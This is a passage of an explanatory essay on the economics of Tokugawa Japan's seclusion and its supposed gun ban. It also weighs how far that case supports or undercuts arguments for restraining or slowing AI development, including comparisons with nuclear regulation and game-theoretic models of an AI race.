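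An earlier estimate, by J. Richard Huber in 1971, put the gain at as much as 65 percent. Bernhofen and Brown object that Huber measured urban workers' wages, which are a poor guide to national income, and that his period ran into the late 1870s, when Japan was importing Western techniques as well as goods. To exclude the effect of new techniques, they chose years in which machinery made up only 0.7 percent of imports.

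Economists call this a static gain. It measures how much better off the same people would be, with the same skills and tools, if they could trade some of what they made for foreign goods. If seclusion prevented someone from building a spinning mill in 1820, and others from learning from it in 1830, the 8 to 9 percent does not include that lost output. Bernhofen and Brown think such dynamic effects are probably much larger.

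The figure also can't be applied to every year since 1639. Cullen points out that in the seventeenth century neither side wanted much from the other beyond silk and metal. The demand for Japanese silk and tea after 1859 owed much to luck, including a crisis in European silk production. Industrialisation changed what other countries could sell to Japan, so a policy that had once excluded expensive luxuries now excluded cheap cloth and metal. Bernhofen and Brown cite figures showing that between the 1780s and 1840 new machinery and methods cut the real price of British cotton cloth and yarn by three quarters, and that of iron by three fifths.

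### Income compared with Britain, China and Italy

The cost of technology that Japan never learned is harder to estimate, but long-run income figures give some idea of its possible size. *Japan and the Great Divergence, 730-1874* (Bassino, Broadberry and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs Japanese income per head and compares it with estimates for other countries. The table gives the figures in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences.

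| Year | Japan | Britain | Italy | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 667 | 1,077 | 1,224 | 865 | 682 |
| 1800 | 828 | 2,080 | 1,327 | 614 | 569 |
| 1850 | 903 | 2,997 | 1,306 | 600 | 556 |
| 1870 | 1,011 | 3,856 | 1,470 | 618 | 526 |

(The later Japanese figures are for 1804, 1846 and 1874.)

Japanese income per head was about 62 percent of the British level in 1600, 42 percent in 1721, 40 percent in 1804 and 30 percent in 1846. The largest fall, between 1600 and 1721, came before steam power affected incomes. Japan's population nearly doubled in that period, while its income per head barely moved. Japan almost kept pace with Britain between 1721 and 1804, then fell further behind during the Industrial Revolution. The decline continued after the ports opened, reaching 24 percent in 1874. *How did Japan catch-up with the West?* (Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu, 2025) gives slightly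 higher percentages but the same pattern. In its estimates, Japan began to gain on Britain only after 1890, and on Western Europe as a whole only after the First World War.

These figures are uncertain. Bassino and colleagues allow an average error of 10 percent either way for the Tokugawa period. They estimated farm output from records of land and harvests, but had no comparable records for crafts and services. They inferred output in those sectors from town size and population density, using relationships measured in Japanese prefectures between 1874 and 1909. The economic historian Yuzuru Kumon has objected that there is no direct evidence of growth in these sectors. His objection matters more for estimates of how rich Japan was overall than for the estimated growth from 1721 to 1804, which came from a 20 percent rise in farm output while the population stood still.

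If seclusion caused the gap with Britain, more open countries should have done better than Japan. China and India did worse, but they are imperfect comparisons because China restricted Western trade to the port of Canton until 1842 and India came under British rule. Italy is a better comparison because it never closed itself off from the rest of Europe. Its income went from above Britain's in 1600 to less than half of it in 1850, a larger decline relative to Britain than Japan's. Most of the world fell behind Britain in these centuries, including countries that kept their ports open.

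### What Japan gained from the closed centuries

Cullen argues that seclusion was a rational policy that worked in its time. Japan had more than two centuries of peace. Farm productivity rose sharply in the seventeenth century, alongside a wide range of technical innovation. The coastal trade was probably the largest in the world. By the 1850s, Japan's food output was high even by the Asian standards of a century later. When foreign buyers appeared, a network of merchants and skilled producers was already in place to supply them, and raw silk output more than doubled within ten years.

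It is harder to say how much of this Japan owed to seclusion. Closing the country helped keep the lords in check, but it had little to do with the absence of a serious threat from China or Europe. A Japan open to foreign trade might have grown just as well in the eighteenth century, as long as the lords did not go back to war.

Japan escaped colonisation, but it is also unclear whether seclusion was the reason. Cullen says we cannot know whether earlier dealings with the West would have ruined Japan, as they did other Asian countries, or pushed it to unify sooner. In 1855 Siam (now Thailand) signed a treaty much like Japan's. It traded heavily and lost territory but stayed independent, so an Asian state could survive without seclusion. Seclusion did mean that Japan met the industrial powers with its own institutions intact, and after they had seen how costly it was to fight over China.

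### Catching up

Attempts to catch up began before Perry arrived. After the humiliation of 1808, the Saga domain looked for ways to fight foreign warships. Takeo City's *The Phaeton Incident* dates Saga's serious study of Western tactics to about twenty years later, under Nabeshima Shigeyoshi, a chief counsellor who went to Nagasaki to learn. In 1850 Saga built Japan's first reverberatory furnace, which melts iron with heat reflected from its roof so that the metal does not touch the fuel. The builders had never seen one and worked from an 1826 Dutch book about the gun foundry at Liège. Their early castings failed, but within a few years they were making usable iron cannon, and after Perry's first visit the shogunate ordered fifty of them for new batteries off Edo.

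Saga's furnace shows that the Japanese could acquire an industrial technique under seclusion, from a book and without a foreign instructor, but that the process was slow. The domain finished the furnace 24 years after the book was published and more than four decades after the Phaeton incident.

The Satsuma domain had similar trouble with cotton. Its lord, Shimazu Nariakira, owned an English book on machine spinning, but his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu read only Dutch. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) reports that translators in Nagasaki took a year to put the book into Dutch for him. Satsuma's cotton mill opened in 1867, eleven years after Shimazu hired Ishikawa.

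The Meiji government gradually removed many of these obstacles. *Japan's Industrial Revolution* notes that the roughly 270 domains had each kept their own forces. The government abolished the domains in 1871 and could then tax and spend as one state. Yet Juhász and colleagues find that in 1883, twenty-five years after the trade treaty, about four fifths of Japan's exports were still primary products. Manufactures grew to about 60 percent of exports by 1896. By 1910, Japanese cotton mills produced nearly as much per unit of capital as British ones.

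Juhász and colleagues attribute the delay to language. In library catalogues, they found only eight Western technical books translated into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but 608 by 1900. The earlier count probably misses manuscripts, which is how much of the early work on gun-founding circulated. Before anyone could translate on the later scale, somebody had to invent Japanese words for things like the telegraph, and translators had to agree on them. After Perry's arrival, the shogunate set up an institute for this, which published an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862. The Meiji government paid for much of the translation that followed.

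The three economists tested whether the books mattered by measuring how closely the vocabulary of each industry's technical manuals matched that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Japanese industries with a closer match, such as textiles, increased their exports faster, but only once the translations were available. On average, the same industries had no such advantage in countries without technical books in their own languages. This is good evidence that translation helped, although mills also needed capital, schools and people who could repair the machines.

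Their findings also weaken the case against seclusion. In 1870, 84 percent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Readers of Arabic had 71, and readers of Chinese and Turkish were little better off, although their countries had been open to foreign merchants for decades or longer. Seclusion made this shortage worse in Japan by keeping foreign teachers out and limiting the study of Western languages mostly to Dutch. But the shogunate could have had its official translators work on dictionaries and engineering manuals without admitting more foreign ships.

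## How is the case used in arguments about restraining AI, and does it fit?

Perrin wrote about guns in Japan to encourage people who wanted to control nuclear weapons. Later writers used the story in broader arguments about whether anyone can hold a technology back, and some of those arguments now concern AI.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, cites the Tokugawa case as a reason for hope. In a Verfassungsblog essay, he lists some twenty cases against the common view that competition makes restraint hopeless because a state or company that held back would only leave the technology to a less careful one. Some are long delays, which he sorts by cause, and the Tokugawa "firearms ban" is his example of a delay imposed by a government. Others are technologies that states considered and dropped, such as the physicist Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb and most of the 31 to 38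 nuclear weapons programmes that countries have started or contemplated. Maas thinks people should be less sure that restraining AI is impossible, though he does not think it would be easy.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, draws nearly the opposite lesson. For *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, he looked for every large-scale ban of the past thousand years, meaning an official injunction against a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group, and found about forty. A handful lasted a century or more. By his count, guns were banned in Japan for one century, silk reeling in Italy for two and exploration ships in Ming China for three. He plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that later bans were shorter, which he attributes to the faster turnover of technology. He also argues that a technology banned in one place will thrive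 in another, so a ban can only postpone it.

In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and his co-author Bhaskar ask whether societies have ever consciously refused a new technology, and find instead "a pronounced pattern of proliferation". They define containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down a technology. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, one of the book's examples of failed containment is the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict printing. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect scores of states and other groups to develop AI whatever regulators do, because of geopolitical competition, the money at stake and the open culture of research. They still insist that containment must be possible, and propose ten steps towards it.

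Maas says Japan's ban on guns lasted 250 years, and Kelly says it lasted a century. The figures can differ this much because no law banned guns, so there are no dates to check them against. Kelly also counts severe taxes and restrictions to narrow purposes as prohibition, so the shogunate's licensing of gunsmiths might qualify. But licensing began in 1607 and lasted about as long as the shogunate, which is much closer to Maas's figure than to Kelly's.

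Kelly's claim that bans are getting shorter also has a statistical problem, because his chart includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began forty years before he drew the chart could appear only if it had lasted less than forty years, while one from 1600 could have lasted four centuries. The points would therefore tend to slope downwards even if bans were lasting as long as ever. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 can't appear on such a chart because it is still in force.

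### Two arguments from one case

The hopeful argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The shogunate had a powerful technology within reach.
2. It decided to hold that technology back.
3. It succeeded for two centuries or more.
4. States today have comparable power over AI.
5. So states today can hold AI back.

Better guns were certainly within Japan's reach, since its smiths made matchlocks by the thousand and officials had seen flintlocks, but it is harder to find a decision to forgo them. The shogunate wanted to control rival lords rather than reject the gun, and the design stood still mainly because peace had removed the need for a better one. A government that wanted to restrain AI as successfully would need to reduce the demand for better AI as well as the supply, and it is hard to think of a measure that would do both.

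The argument is weakest where it compares Japan's warring houses to today's world powers. lupusyonderboy observes that Tokugawa Japan was about as close to an enclosed system as a complex society gets, so disarming its warring houses was almost like disarming the world's powers. (Totman, writing for the Association for Asian Studies, would object that Japan was never uniquely closed, but no foreign army was arming the lords.) If Japan stands for the whole world, the shogunate stands for a world government. It had beaten its rivals in war and held the lords' families in Edo. Nobody has such a hold over the United States and China. The case is therefore some evidence that an authority above all the competitors can restrain them, but very little evidence that one competitor can restrain itself while the others remain free.

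The warning treats Japan as one country among many:

1. Japan chose to go without new technology.
2. Other countries went on developing it.
3. Their lead allowed them to dictate terms to Japan.
4. A state that restrained AI alone would end up in the same position.
5. So unilateral restraint, by one state while others remain free to continue, fails.

Other countries did keep developing technology, and their warships forced Japan to sign the treaties of the 1850s. But the shogunate never chose to go without steam engines, since it closed the country more than a century before steam power mattered anywhere. Closure also cannot be the whole reason Japan fell behind, because Italy stayed open and lost more ground to Britain.

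The policy served the shogunate's purposes for about two centuries, so calling it a failure is also too simple. It left Japan without control over tariffs and foreign residents for roughly half a century afterward, but Japan kept its independence. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might accept a comparable loss in return for restraint. But if the leading AI power could disarm all the others, as some expect, a country in Japan's position might lose much more than Japan did.

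### Maas's example without the ban

Maas's entry is wrong because the shogunate did not ban guns. He could replace it with a narrower entry about the licensing of gunsmiths. The shogunate's travel ban of 1635 might be a better example. It kept Japanese shipwrights from building oceangoing ships for more than two hundred years, although it was meant to restrict travellers, not shipbuilding.

His wider argument, that states sometimes give up technologies that would have been useful to them, does not need the Japanese entry. The abandoned nuclear programmes support it much better, because they are recent, the stakes were high, and the governments concerned had rivals. He also reports that English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This is almost the reverse of the Japanese case, in which later writers invented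 a ban that nobody at the time had to obey.

The mistake affects how far one should trust the rest of the list. Maas rightly warns that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that states built and rarely hear of those they abandoned. But the Japanese gun case shows that people can also overestimate restraint, since a good story about it can circulate for decades after specialists have rejected it. Maas calls his examples "candidate cases" and the essay work in progress, and each example needs the checking that Japanese historians gave Perrin's account.

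### Does so old a case count?

Some people would reject the Japanese example whatever the facts about guns, because they think we can learn nothing about modern technology from premodern societies. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner gave a careful version of this view, arguing that before capitalism no steady economic pressure guided technical change, so its course depended more on accident.

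Maas replies to such arguments in *No True Scotland*, though without discussing Japan. He considers five ways of deciding which societies count as properly technological: familiar monuments and institutions, lasting art, how well they met their people's needs, survival against rivals, and a contribution to the Industrial Revolution. He finds all of them arbitrary or unclear. For instance, if only societies with certain technologies count as civilisations, then every civilisation developed those technologies by definition. He takes the Industrial Revolution test most seriously, but historians disagree too much about what caused the Industrial Revolution for the test to settle which societies to leave out. He adds that slow change can help researchers, because they can follow the effects of one invention before the next arrives. He would admit evidence from every society and then decide how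 much weight it deserves.

That seems right, and Heilbroner's point also matters here. A Japanese gunsmith with a better design had hardly any customers for it, while an AI developer with a better model has a great many. Maas concedes something similar in the earlier essay, where he writes that past unilateral restraint was easier when a technology was far from making money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weak or absent in AI. Tokugawa gun-making met at least one of them, since the main licensed workshops answered to a single government that was also their chief customer.

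### One country or all of them

Another objection applies to many of Maas's cases, including recent ones. Hardly anyone doubts that a government could slow AI within its own borders, but doing so might handicap that country while the technology advanced elsewhere. Japan is a clear example, since the shogunate's control of its gunsmiths did not slow gunmaking in Europe.

Jeffrey Heninger offers a counterexample in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. After 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules until new nuclear power stations were unprofitable. The rules applied only in the United States, yet countries that build reactors today still use designs developed before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, follows the design of one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969. Heninger's explanation is that most innovation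 in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and if regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not re-form abroad. Copying is much easier because the designs already exist and are known to work, so preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread.

American rules were probably not the only reason that reactor design stalled, since accidents and cheap fossil fuels discouraged investors in other countries too. But the example differs from the Japanese case because the United States led the world in reactors. Japan led in nothing that Britain needed for its industry, so Japanese restraint could not slow anyone else. Heninger also mentions Ming China, which stopped sending out its treasure fleets in the early 1400s, and thinks this delayed colonialism worldwide by about fifty years. If he is right, restraint by a leading country delayed colonialism but did not prevent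 it, as the Portuguese still built an ocean empire.

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but gives his own views, describes two ways a leading developer or country could act alone. It could "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work and slowing down only as long as it stays ahead, or it could drop out of the race and let others pass. Burning a lead gains no more time than the lead provides, and dropping out does not remove the danger from those who continue. Coordinated restraint avoids these problems, but it requires treaties, inspections or other means of enforcement between countries, and Carlsmith worries that these measures could concentrate power.

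Whether countries would agree to restrain AI depends on what they stand to gain by cheating. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In his example, humanity has a 50 percent chance of extinction if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

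Suppose your country values extinction at 0, a world it dominates at 1, and a world that neither side dominates at *m*. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × *m*, so holding back is better whenever *m* is above about 0.56. But if the rival rushes, your country is better off rushing too, since getting there first lowers the risk and gives it the world it prefers. Mutual restraint and mutual rushing are both stable, and which one happens depends largely on what each side expects of the other.

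People who use Perry's arrival in Japan as a warning about AI leave out the shared danger from AI that might lead both sides to stop. In the 1850s, a steam warship did not threaten to destroy the country that built it, so Britain and the United States had no reason to want a mutual halt. The warning is more persuasive if one side does not believe in the danger, because, as Carlsmith acknowledges, that side will race whatever the other does.

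### Tokugawa Japan and AI on six points

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He did so in a 3,800-word essay, days after an employee had resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development to reduce risks* quotes his phrase "We Must Pace the Frontier". ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that the slowdown is meant to give safety measures time to catch up. Kelly's conclusion that bans only postpone a technology is not an objection to this proposal, since Amodei wants postponement.

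Amodei also worries about who would benefit from a slowdown. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as calling China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a substantial lead in compute (the processing power needed to train and run models), and that they should not make it easier for China's government to catch up. A company can consistently support both a slowdown and a democratic lead if the slowdown is global, or if it lasts no longer than the lead.

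The table compares the Japanese case with AI on the points that matter most to such proposals.

| | Tokugawa Japan | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive for restraint | Keeping out missionaries, controlling the lords | Gaining time for safety work |
| Rivals | Far away, and little threat before 1800 | Close behind and moving fast |
| Leader or follower | Follower in industrial technology | The United States leads, China is second |
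| Detecting violations | Registers and informers; many hidden guns | Large computing sites are visible; new algorithms are not |
| Copying | Slow, even with a book | Easy once a model exists and its files get out |
| Time to catch up | Several decades after 1853 | Months at present, possibly much longer later |

The difference in motive affects how strict the controls must be. The shogunate could tolerate thousands of guns in farmhouses because a farmer shooting at boar did not threaten its rule. People who fear that a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe can't tolerate many exceptions. Japan's success with loose controls is therefore a poor guide to whether tight ones would work.

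How long a country can safely hold back a technology depends on how fast its rivals advance. Japan kept essentially the same gun for about three centuries, and for most of that time this did it no harm. By contrast, Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and only months behind the leading American ones. If the United States gave up its lead by slowing down, it would gain months of extra safety work, far less than the generations of peace that seclusion gave Japan.

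Technological leadership and ease of detection both favour restraint more now than they did in Tokugawa Japan. The United States could affect the frontier of AI by slowing down, whereas Japan never had that influence over the technology it restricted. Training a leading model also takes a great deal of specialised hardware, which is harder to hide than a matchlock in a village roof. AI Impacts points out that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, so a regulator would have few firms to watch. This advantage could shrink as better algorithms reduce the hardware needed. Restraint also requires real inspection. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them.

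Because AI models are easy to copy, restraint helps only if it comes early. The Saga domain took 24 years to build a working furnace from a Dutch book, while anyone with suitable hardware can run a finished AI model as soon as they have its files. If Heninger is right that it is easier to prevent an invention than to stop its spread, a slowdown would do the most good before a dangerous model exists. Tokugawa controls came long after guns had spread across the country, when the shogunate could only register the guns people already had.

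Japan's record on catching up is mixed. lupusyonderboy, drawing on Astroth, writes that the shogunate was out of money by the mid-nineteenth century and urged the lords it had tried to disarm to make their own guns. By then it was too late to matter against Perry. Yet after 1868 the new government took thousands of old matchlocks out of storage, fitted them with modern firing mechanisms and used them against rebellious samurai. Industry took decades longer to catch up, but Japan could learn from foreign books and teachers, and the machines it was copying did not improve themselves. A country that stopped AI work today might catch up quickly by copying published models. But if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, the leader might pull away faster than anyone could follow.
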